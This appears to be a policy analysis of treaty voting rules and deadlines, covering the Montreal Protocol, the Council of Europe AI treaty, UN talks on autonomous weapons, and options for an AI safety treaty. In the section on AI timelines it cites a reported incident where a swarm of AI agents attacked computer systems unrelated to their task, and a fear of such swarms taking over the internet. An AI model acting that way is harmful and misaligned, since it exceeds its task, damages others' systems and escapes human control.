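The negotiators knew in 1987 that the science was incomplete, so they required the members to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. Panels of experts had to report before each review. The members' options after a review depended on whether they wanted to change an existing limit or add a new chemical.

Under Article 2(9), members can adjust the amount and timing of cuts in chemicals that the treaty already covers. The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment six months before the meeting where members will consider it, and members must make every effort to reach consensus before they can vote. An adjustment needs no parliament's approval and binds every member, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the official notice.

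Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the members that ratify it. The 1987 text was less clear, because it also said that a decision to add a chemical would take effect once two-thirds of the voting members accepted it. The members deleted that sentence in 1990.

Countries adopted both adjustments and an amendment at the 1997 meeting. According to a United Nations notice, the adjustments would take effect in six months. The amendment needed twenty ratifications and could not take effect before January 1999. It entered into force in November 1999, just over two years after its adoption, and only for the countries that had ratified it.

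Amendments can leave countries with different obligations for a long time. The Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals began with 12 substances and later added 20 more. Australia has accepted none of the 20, while India has accepted 8 and China 11. The ozone treaty's members reduced this problem in 1990 by extending the trade limits, so that a country that had not accepted the controls on a chemical would count as a non-member for trade in that chemical.

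### Who has to agree to an adjustment

Originally, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and those supporters had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption. This protected the large users, who would have to make most of the cuts. UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) replaced the consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities among the developing countries voting and among the other countries voting. An adjustment still needs two-thirds of all votes.

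Suppose the treaty has 100 members, 70 of them developing countries, and all 100 vote. A two-thirds majority requires at least 67 votes.

| Yes votes from developing countries | Yes votes from other countries | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 70 | Fails |
| 70 | 15 | 85 | Fails |
| 51 | 16 | 67 | Passes |
| 37 | 30 | 67 | Passes |
| 35 | 30 | 65 | Fails |

The 70 developing countries have enough votes for two-thirds, but they still need 16 of the other 30, so 15 of those 30 can block a text that 85 members support. The separate-majority rule protects only the smaller group in this example, because if just 35 developing countries vote yes, the proposal can't reach 67 votes even if all 30 others support it.

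Replacing the consumption test also protected the influence of countries that stopped using CFCs early. If votes had depended on current consumption, those countries would have been the first to lose influence. By the late 1990s, developing countries would have accounted for nearly all consumption and could have met the test by themselves.

Developing countries gained another protection in 1990. A country that cannot meet its obligations because the promised money or technology has not arrived can notify the secretariat. The other members must then consider the matter, and they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against that country in the meantime. This made it safer for developing countries to accept limits that others might tighten by vote.

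Few governments accept such a procedure. Of 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015, 335 have their own rules on amendment, with 491 procedures among them. In more than half of those procedures, every member can veto an amendment. In about 39%, a majority can adopt one, but a state that dislikes it can stay out of it. Only 16 can bind a state that neither accepts the change nor leaves the treaty, and most of those concern narrow or minor matters.

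By 2015, treaties that let a majority adopt changes and other members opt out had an average of 2.75 amendments, compared with 0.87 for treaties that required every member's consent before a change took effect. The easier procedure probably explains some of this gap, but states may also choose it for subjects they expect to change often.

### A vote that members have hardly needed

Grist's *UN Climate Talks Are Built on Consensus. That's Part of the Problem* reports that the ozone treaty's members did not vote on anything until 2016, but doesn't say what that vote was about. If this is correct, they adopted all the adjustments of 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2007 by consensus. The only later adjustments, in 2018, concerned small remaining uses of one group of chemicals. There is no sign that members have ever used a vote to impose a tighter limit on a country that objected.

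The possibility of a vote may still have mattered, as it seems to in the European Union. A country that was alone in opposing an adjustment knew that the others could adopt it anyway. It would then have to comply or leave the treaty, and leaving would expose it to the trade limits. The threat of a vote was therefore more serious in the ozone talks than at the Law of the Sea conference, where an outvoted state could decline to ratify. But because the rule was never used, nobody can tell how much it influenced the ozone talks.

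The 1987 text also used voting rules to make a planned cut hard to stop. The 50% cut would apply from July 1998 unless two-thirds of the voting members, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. In the WTO's fisheries agreement, by contrast, the existing limits on subsidies will lapse if members cannot agree on further ones.

### From a 50% cut to a phase-out

Members tightened the treaty within three years of adopting it, and then did so repeatedly:

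| Meeting | Adjustments, binding on all members | Amendments, binding on those that ratify |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Original CFCs to end by 2000 in developed countries | More CFCs and two solvents; the Multilateral Fund |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | That date moved forward to 1996 | Methyl bromide, a pesticide, and HCFCs, an early substitute for CFCs |
| Montreal, 1997 | Tighter schedules | Licences for imports and exports |
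| Beijing, 1999 | Changes to existing schedules | Another chemical; further limits on HCFCs |
| Montreal, 2007 | Faster phase-out of HCFCs | None |
| Kigali, 2016 | None | HFCs, a later group of substitutes |

The Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) includes the later changes, so readers can compare the original and final limits. Under the 1987 schedule, a developed country could have used, in total, nearly fourteen times its 1986 amount of CFCs between July 1989 and the end of 2009. Under the tightened schedule, it could use five times that amount, apart from a few essential uses. Adjustments produced this whole difference, and no country had to ratify a new agreement.

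The Kigali Amendment took longer. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and companies had adopted them largely because of the treaty. Micronesia and Mauritius first proposed adding them in 2009. In 2015 members agreed to hold extra meetings and aim to finish in 2016. They finished just before 7 a.m. on the day after the Kigali meeting was due to end, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016).

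That date was a soft deadline, but members had prepared for it. *Montreal Protocol at 30* (Birmpili, 2018), by the head of the treaty's secretariat, describes how they sorted a long list of concerns into specific technical problems and tried to solve those before arguing over the wording. Negotiators also had estimates of what each proposal would achieve. India's schedule for developing countries would have avoided about a third as much warming pollution by 2050 as the North American one, and it would have cost the Multilateral Fund more.

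The amendment set different dates for different groups of countries. Most developed countries began cutting their use of HFCs in 2019 and must cut it by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries had to stop increasing their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045. A smaller group has until 2028 to stop increasing its use and until 2047 to cut it by 85%. The amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019, after easily passing its threshold of twenty ratifications. Birmpili expects it to avoid up to half a degree of warming by the end of the century.

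Members have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals the treaty controls. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) notes that the ozone layer is healing. According to the 2022 international scientific assessment, it should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Birmpili cites an estimate that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013.

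### Did cheap substitutes do the work?

Sceptics argue that the treaty succeeded because companies found good substitutes for CFCs, and that its rules would have achieved little otherwise. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's supply. Some, such as DuPont, were already working on alternatives and could expect to profit if governments banned CFCs.

But Birmpili writes that in the 1980s alternatives either did not exist or seemed too expensive or impractical, and some of the main industries opposed any controls. CFCs and similar chemicals were used in thousands of products. Because of the treaty, companies could expect the market for CFCs to shrink, which gave them a reason to invest in replacements. Brandi and colleagues describe how some businesses that had lobbied against the treaty were calling for stricter limits by the early 1990s, because they had substitutes to sell.

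The treaty's weak start may have helped. If the negotiators had insisted on a complete phase-out in 1987, the governments whose companies had no substitutes might have refused. Britain's ICI was behind its American competitors, and Reinstein thinks this partly explains Europe's resistance. A 50% cut was enough to start the search for alternatives, and an easy adjustment procedure let members act on the results within three years.

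The sceptics are right that the procedure was not enough by itself. The phase-out was slower for uses where substitutes took longer to arrive. Developed countries had to stop using CFCs in 1996, but members kept granting exemptions for asthma inhalers for many years. Members were still considering exemptions for methyl bromide in 2016. The voting rules and trade limits were the same for these uses as for fridges, so the difference probably came from the technology.

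Expert advice helped members judge whether a claimed lack of substitutes was real. In 1988 governments and companies began setting up a joint panel to assess which chemicals industry could replace and how soon. Reinstein recalls that when another delegate suggested banning two forms of a solvent during the 1990 talks, he turned to the company experts sitting behind him. They told him that one form did not harm the ozone layer and had different uses, so negotiators left it out. Companies may exaggerate the difficulty of replacing a profitable product, but in the ozone talks, competitors with a substitute to sell had a reason to contradict them.

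## How deadlines and consensus have shaped the first AI negotiations

Governments have completed two rounds of talks on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to spend another two years discussing them. In each round, a few governments got the obligations they most disliked removed.

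### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, though all 27 EU countries belong to it. In June 2022 its ministers told a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence to negotiate a binding treaty. The committee was supposed to finish in November 2023, but the ministers gave it more time. It completed the text in March 2024, and the ministers adopted it on 17 May.

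Only the 46 members could vote. The United States, Canada and Japan took part as observers, while China, India and Russia were absent. The committee sought a text that every government present could accept. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), two participants dominated the talks: the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU countries, and the United States, which had no vote.

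The draft changed most on two subjects:

| Subject | Draft published in February 2023 | Final treaty | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Covered, like public bodies | Each state decides whether and how to apply the treaty's duties to them | United States, Canada, Japan, United Kingdom |
| National security | Only national defence excluded | National security excluded too | EU governments |

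The United States made clear from the start that it could accept binding rules only on government uses of AI, including work that companies do for public agencies. President Biden could give orders to federal agencies under existing law, but Congress was still debating how to regulate companies. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out, while the Americans wanted it to cover them only if a state opted in. The Americans largely prevailed, but the Commission did get a requirement that each state explain its choice when it ratifies.

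The two sides swapped positions on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, so that a country such as China could not join without accepting limits on how its security services use AI. But EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the EU's AI Act, and they did not authorize the Commission to include it in the treaty. The United States eventually gave way.

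### Was it the deadline or the wish to include the United States?

The deadline probably had little to do with either change. The American position on companies came from the limits of American law, which a few more months of talks in Strasbourg would not have changed. The EU's position on national security came from its members' views about who should control their security services. The United States had also announced its position on companies at the start, whereas a rushed negotiator tends to give way near the end.

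The wish for American support explains the change on companies, since Germany, France, Spain and several other EU countries, along with the Commission, cared more about attracting many members than about writing a demanding text. It doesn't explain the exclusion of national security, because the United States opposed that exclusion.

The timetable had a clearer effect on who could influence the text. The Commission had slowed the talks until it received its negotiating instructions in November 2022, so serious bargaining began only in spring 2023, about half a year before the original deadline. Campaign groups had little time to comment on each draft. Governments also excluded them from the drafting group, partly to save time and partly because negotiating positions had been leaking. The campaigners wanted the treaty to cover companies and national security. More time might have helped them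 make their case, but they would still have had to persuade governments with strong reasons to refuse.

Finishing in 2024 may even have helped, because the Biden administration signed the treaty that September, four months before Donald Trump returned to office. But Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under Trump, so the Council's members weakened the text for a government that will probably not join. Meyer describes how consensus lets a state get a treaty weakened and then stay out of it, but here the United States didn't even have a vote. As at the Law of the Sea conference, the majority wanted American participation, so having enough votes to pass a stronger text was of little use.

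The concession on companies may still have been reasonable. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom had backed the American position, and all three have signed. The EU countries gave up little because the AI Act already regulates companies. The loss falls mainly on people in other member countries, whose governments can now ratify without applying the treaty's duties to companies. This could be a serious gap, since campaigners argued that most of the risks to human rights come from the private sector.

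The treaty is shallow for EU countries, which have to change very little to join because complying with the AI Act is enough to satisfy it. The treaty also creates no new rights, though it requires governments to assess the risks of AI systems and let people challenge decisions that affect them.

The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council members, to enter into force. By November 2025, eighteen months after the text was adopted, sixteen states and the European Union had signed it, but it was not yet in force. A negotiation that took about two years had therefore produced no binding obligations. In June 2025, the Commission had proposed that the EU ratify the treaty. Hoxtell expected it to reach the threshold but was less sure that enough countries outside Europe would join to give it much influence.

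### Weapons talks under a consensus rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a framework to which members add protocols on particular kinds of weapons. They have adopted five, including ones on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, the most recent in 2003. The current talks concern weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention.

The consensus rule comes in large part from custom. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) say only that the conference takes decisions in accordance with Article 8 of the convention, without mentioning consensus. Under Article 8, a majority of members can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol, but states adopt the protocol in the same way as the convention itself, which they adopted without a vote in 1980. Opponents of a protocol would therefore have a good argument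 that it needs consensus, even if a majority had called the conference.

In practice, one country can stop even routine business. In March 2022, Russia refused to adopt the agenda of a five-day meeting because sanctions had kept its delegates from travelling to Geneva. Members lost two days to the dispute and spent the other three in informal sessions. Russia also forced the November 2024 annual meeting to proceed informally by demanding limits on observers (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

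One of the two deadlines for the talks came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who in 2023 called on governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. This deadline was very soft because neither of them could penalize a government that ignored it. In March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the expert talks in Geneva, said that governments would realistically miss it, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

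The experts' own deadline worked better. Their mandate expired in 2026, and they had to report to the convention's five-yearly review conference, due that November. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes how the chair skipped the usual general debate and urged delegates not to raise new ideas. During one week of talks in March, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September.

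They could do so partly because they had put off the hardest question, whether the rules would be binding. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft, described possible rules "without prejudging" the answer. The United States and Russia could accept a report that left this open, and the November conference then had to deal with it.

### From negotiating to elaborating

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, circulated a slower plan, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. Løvold (2026) reported both plans in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

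The conference ran through its last night and reached agreement on the morning of 21 November. The table compares the result with the earlier proposals.

| | Seven states | Chair's draft of 23 October | Agreed on 21 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate a protocol | Negotiate a protocol | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus |
| Target date | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Legally binding? | Yes | Yes | Members decide after drafting it |

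Negotiators kept the chair's date but dropped his commitment to a protocol. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States wanted voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons.

A made-up example shows why a reluctant government might accept the weaker mandate. Suppose it would lose 10 under binding rules, 1 under voluntary guidelines, and 3 in goodwill if it blocked a mandate that nearly everyone wants. If it thinks talks on a protocol have a 40% chance of ending in binding rules it cannot avoid, its expected loss from those talks is 4. That is more than the 3 it would lose by blocking them, so it blocks them. If the mandate leaves the legal form open, the government can hold out for guidelines and lose only 1, so it accepts.

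That government could also veto a finished protocol, but by then the other members would have a complete text that they could take to the General Assembly, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did. It is therefore safer for an opponent to block the mandate than to wait and block the protocol.

Observers disagreed about the outcome. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

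The campaigners' description is accurate when the new mandate is compared with the chair's draft. Nakamitsu also has a point, because the previous mandate asked only for a set of elements that an instrument might contain, and members have now agreed to draft the instrument itself. If they finish it, supporters of a treaty will have a text they can use elsewhere, even if the United States and Russia refuse to make it binding. But drafting by consensus gives those two countries two more years to weaken it.

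### How many states want binding rules?

On 29 October 2026, three weeks before the conference, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

The vote shows wide support for starting negotiations, but Løvold quotes the resolution as asking for "an instrument", which could include voluntary guidelines. Other counts of support are lower:

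| What was counted | States |
|---|---|
| Votes for the First Committee resolution | 163 |
| Support for a binding instrument at any time up to August 2026 | 130 |
| Support for a binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one, during the November conference | 98 |
| Readiness to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, by August 2026 | Over 70 |

The last three figures come from Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty. The group was counting different things, and the convention has only 128 members while the UN has 193, so the figures don't necessarily show that support fell. But probably far fewer than 163 governments would vote for a specific binding text.

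There may still be enough support to start negotiations without consensus. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that 65 members are enough to convene a negotiating conference under Article 8, and reports that 66 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. That is a margin of only one member, and some of the 66 might not want to act against the wishes of the United States. Even if a conference were convened, the dispute over consensus would return when it tried to adopt a protocol.

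### The case for leaving the convention

In 2022 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic urged governments to negotiate elsewhere, blaming the lack of progress on four problems: members did not share a goal, they decided by consensus, they had no deadlines, and some of them tried to shut out campaign groups. That July, members could not even agree whether to meet for ten or twenty days the following year.

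Human Rights Watch recommended that states committed to making new law negotiate in a process open to campaigners and international organisations, with a clear and ambitious deadline and majority votes on both procedure and substance. The proposal followed the model of the treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, which were all negotiated outside deadlocked forums.

Events since then have partly tested this advice. The convention's members gave their experts a deadline, and the experts met it with an agreed report. But the members kept the consensus rule and still have no mandate for a treaty. This suggests that a deadline alone was not enough, although the deadline was soft and nobody knows whether a voting rule would have produced a treaty worth having.

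The usual reply is that a treaty without the main military powers would not restrain them. In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain that many states consider consensus essential in disarmament because it makes agreements credible and more likely to be carried out. Being outvoted will not make a government give up a weapon it believes it needs for its security.

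The landmine ban's record gives each side some support, but autonomous weapons may be harder to stigmatise than landmines. Electronic jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so an army under fire has a strong reason to let the drone choose its own target. Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether a person or a program chose the target, whereas a minefield is easier to recognise.

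But the consensus talks have not restrained the military powers either, so a treaty that leaves them out should be compared with no treaty. A partial treaty could stop its members from buying or exporting these weapons, and might make some outsiders more cautious. Its main drawback is that governments would have less time and attention for the Geneva talks, where the United States and Russia are at least present. Governments could also do both, for example by continuing in Geneva until 2028 while preparing a conference elsewhere. In den Bosch had warned in March that failure could lead some countries to seek a breakaway treaty. That prospect was evidently not enough to make the opponents accept a stronger mandate in November.

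### How far this applies to advanced AI

Both cases are weak evidence about a treaty on the most advanced AI systems. The Council of Europe's treaty deals mainly with how public authorities use AI, and the Geneva talks deal with one military use of it. Neither set of negotiators was trying to limit how powerful an AI system companies or governments could build.

A minor dispute over research may be the most relevant part of the Council's talks. Campaigners wanted clear obligations to begin while developers were still designing a system. Government officials generally resisted detailed rules on research. They feared such rules would slow innovation, and argued that the harm to people's rights occurs when somebody uses a system. The final treaty mentions the whole life of an AI system but leaves states free to decide what to do about its early stages. If the danger comes from building a very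 capable system, a treaty would have to regulate the stage at which these governments were least willing to be bound.

The national security exclusion would matter even more. A government that regards advanced AI as a military asset could use it to exempt the systems that worry other countries most. The EU insisted on this exclusion in talks among mostly friendly democracies, so one would probably be harder to avoid in talks between rivals.

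Which countries a treaty needs also depends on its subject. A government that stops its own agencies from misusing AI protects its residents whatever other countries do, so the Council's treaty can do some good with few members. Restraint on autonomous weapons depends more on what rivals do. A treaty on the most advanced AI systems might need fewer governments, because only a few countries have companies that can build them. But it could hardly work without China, which was absent from the Council's talks. In Geneva, the United States and China were two of 128 members. Neither round shows what those two governments might accept if they bargained directly.

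The two cases also do not show how a hard deadline would work. The Council's ministers extended their own date, and Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026 without the treaty he asked for. The United States accepted binding rules for its own agencies in 2024 and opposed binding rules on weapons in 2026. Both the president and the subject had changed, so the difference should not be attributed to the voting rules.

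The cases illustrate a problem that any AI treaty will face. If governments act early, they know little about what the technology will do, but if they wait, companies and armies may already depend on it. The Council's negotiators dealt with this by writing general principles that should still make sense as AI changes. It is easier to write a lasting duty to respect privacy than a lasting limit on what a company may build, because the company has to know the exact limit, and the right limit could change within months.

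## Which time limits and voting rules suit an AI safety treaty

Most states at a large conference on advanced AI would be agreeing to limit technology they don't have, while a single country that stayed out might be able to cause all the harm the treaty was meant to prevent. The governments that matter most may also have only months to act.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. He points to an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. In September he worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

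Even the pace of the fastest large treaties would be too slow for that timetable. If talks on AI began in December 2026 and went as fast as those on the landmine ban, they would produce a text in November 2027, and the treaty would enter into force in mid-2029.

The danger may be further off than Amodei fears. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI could automate AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. Those forecasts predate the speed-up Amodei describes, but if the later dates are right, there is time for an ordinary negotiation. Amodei also has a commercial interest in AI being seen as powerful, and he acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype.

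Even people who want AI to slow down disagree about a treaty. By mid-September the leaders of OpenAI and other companies had joined Amodei in making commitments. Experts assessed these in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI followed with a proposal in November. That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would rather slow progress through legislation, outside evaluators working inside each company, and coordination with China.

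In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review work by researchers who expect no treaty soon, because the big powers are competing and ratification is slow. These researchers prefer voluntary codes and technical standards. Scholefield and colleagues still recommend a treaty, but accept that governments may act only after AI has caused concrete harm.

### What the United States and China have agreed so far

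*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. A treaty therefore needs these two governments first, but others would have to join before long.

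Fears of a catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit between the United States and China, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two countries agreed there to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents but made no major breakthroughs, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

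In late November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agreement does not limit what either country may build.

A real limit would also affect which country stays ahead in AI. Amodei wants the United States to keep its chip export controls while it seeks China's cooperation, and he argues that a coordinated slowdown need not end the American lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact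 could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

### What the treaty proposals say about voting

The most detailed treaty drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Both drafts would ban training an AI model with more than 10^24 computing operations. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times that many.

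*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two of MIRI's leaders, would create a council of fifteen states. Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, rewrote the draft in November 2025, reducing the council to the United States and China.

| Proposal | Who can change technical limits | Who can change the treaty itself | Duration and exit |
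|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It | A majority of the fifteen-member council | All members, with none objecting | Unlimited; 12 months' notice |
| Scher and colleagues | The technical body, but the United States or China can veto | The United States and China together | Unlimited; 12 months' notice |
| Scholefield and colleagues | National AI safety institutes | Not specified | Not specified |
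| Finke | A new body proposes when to relax the limits, and the parties must agree | Not specified | Five years, with an optional two more; 4 months' notice |

None of the four specifies how many states must adopt the text or ratify it before it takes effect, and none combines a hard deadline for the negotiators with adoption by a supermajority. Scholefield and colleagues do say the treaty could be effective only if it included the United States and China.

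The fifteen-member council would have 24 hours to seek consensus on a technical change and would then vote. Ten members make a quorum, so six could change the limit on training even if the United States and China both voted against it. Yet one small country could block an amendment to the treaty's main text. The United States and China have the most at stake but would have little power to stop changes to the rule they care about most, so they would probably refuse to join.

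Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the United States and China a veto. Other members could suggest amendments but not vote on them, and an amendment would take effect as soon as the two governments agreed, which could be very quick. But the other members would be agreeing in advance to whatever the two decided, and states have rarely accepted anything similar in environmental treaties.

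### When two states have most of the computers

Suppose 190 states vote on a limit on AI training, with 130 in favour and 60 against. Suppose also that two of the opponents, State A and State B, have 50% and 20% of the world's computing power for advanced AI, and the other 188 states share the remaining 30%.

| Rule | Result | Who can block a text |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the states voting | Passes, since it needs 127 votes | Any 64 states |
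| Two-thirds of votes, weighted by computing power | Fails, with 30% at most | State A alone, or State B with others that hold a little over 13% |
| States A and B and any 40 others must ratify | Does not take effect | State A alone, State B alone, or any 149 of the others |

Under the two-thirds rule, the 130 states get a treaty that covers less than a third of the computing power, and A and B can ignore it. The treaty might still matter if its members made something that A and B needed. The supply chain for AI chips is concentrated in a few places, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. But Taiwan is not a UN member and might not have a vote. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, as it does for its nuclear plants.

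Weighting votes by computing power has much the same strengths and weaknesses as weighting them by emissions. It might also encourage governments to declare their chips, since they would get no votes for hidden ones, but they could gain votes by building more data centres. Negotiators would have to decide whether an American company's data centre in another country counts towards the American share or the host's.

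With these numbers, A and B together could also adopt a text over the objections of the other 188 states. A would have a veto but B would not. If the real shares were similar, China would presumably be State B and would reject the rule. Giving B a veto too would require a threshold above 80%. At 85%, any group of other states with more than 15% of the computing power could also block a text.

Naming the key states whose ratification is required is simpler. But a named state may never ratify, as happened with the 1996 nuclear test ban and its list of 44. A list of two is much safer. If each named state were independently 90% likely to ratify, both would ratify 81% of the time, but all 44 only about 1% of the time. The two governments would not decide independently, though, and each might wait for the other.

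The best combination is probably to adopt the text by a two-thirds vote but let it take effect only when both key states, A and B, and a modest number of others have ratified it. The 60 opponents could not stop the others from finishing a text, and the 130 supporters would not have to limit themselves while A and B did not. Either key state could still prevent the treaty from taking effect, and American ratification could fail in the Senate even if the president wanted it.

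### A small group or every country?

Talks between two governments, or a handful, are faster because nobody has to wait for 190 governments to instruct their negotiators. Negotiators can also discuss intelligence about secret data centres that they would never share in a UN meeting. Scher and colleagues also want few parties to have a say over changes, so that the rules can keep up with the technology.

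The case for including every country is partly practical, because data centres can move to countries that have not joined, and partly about fairness. Under both MIRI drafts, only members could run large groups of AI chips, and members could use force as a last resort to stop any country, member or not, from building superintelligence. Governments will not readily accept such rules from a council on which they have no vote.

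Talks could begin among a few countries and then open to others. American, British and Soviet negotiators wrote the 1963 treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test by themselves, and more than a hundred other governments signed it within months. Amending it requires a majority of its members, including all three founders. This gives smaller countries some say without letting them outvote the three nuclear powers that wrote the treaty.

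France and China refused to join the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty was still worthwhile because each test the members gave up reduced the fallout. A single outsider could undermine an AI treaty much more, so the founders would need a plan to bring in the next most capable countries in the couple of years before those countries caught up.

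### What to settle before setting a date

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty seems to support short deadlines. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished ten days later. The US Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October.

But the three governments had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 to work out how to detect explosions. Underground tests were the main difficulty, because they can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and the two sides could not agree on how many visits to allow.

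In 1962 the Americans and British offered a draft that left out underground tests, and in July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted that approach. Countries could mostly detect the other kinds of test from outside the testing country, so the negotiators in Moscow had little left to argue about. The drawback was that underground testing went on for decades.

Governments moved even faster after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments picked up the fallout two days later. Experts met that summer at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, and on 26 September states adopted a convention that requires governments to warn other countries about nuclear accidents that could affect them. The convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect, which it did on 27 October.

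The drafters could use as a model the voluntary guidelines that the agency had published on the same subject in 1985. The convention was also shallow, because it asked governments for information and did not make them change their reactors.

An agreement to report serious AI incidents could probably move about as fast as the 1986 convention. The channel the United States and China agreed on in September is a start. A limit on training is more like the ban on underground tests that negotiators gave up in 1963. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips.

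Before setting a date for such a limit, negotiators should at least know what they will count and how they will check it. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the threshold for controls anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only a model's initial training or later improvements too.

Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route in which the two governments would first make joint declarations and set up secure communications, then tell each other about large training runs in advance, and then test ways of checking chips. They would put the limits into effect only after that.

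Preparation takes time, but the same paper warns against waiting because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. Once such a system existed, a treaty would have to control how people used it as well as how companies trained new ones, which would require much more intrusive inspections. Chips would also spread to more places during the delay.

Early dates for specific technical work might be a reasonable compromise. For example, each side could let inspectors test their methods at one data centre by June, and the governments could set a final date after seeing the results. But a government could blame a failed trial for any further delay.

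### What happens if the date passes

If nothing changes when a negotiating deadline passes, the government happiest with the current AI race gains by stalling. Fear of what AI might do soon is not a hard deadline either, because neither side knows when the danger will arrive, and each may hope to be safer if it develops powerful AI first.

The two governments could create a real deadline by agreeing in advance on what will happen without a treaty. For example, they might announce that if they have no treaty by September, neither will allow a training run larger than any so far for the next twelve months. A government that wanted to avoid this ban would then have to offer the other something. This might work between governments that both want a treaty but expect to haggle over the terms. A reluctant government could refuse to agree to it, just as the big fishing nations could have blocked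 a harsher clause in the WTO's fisheries agreement.

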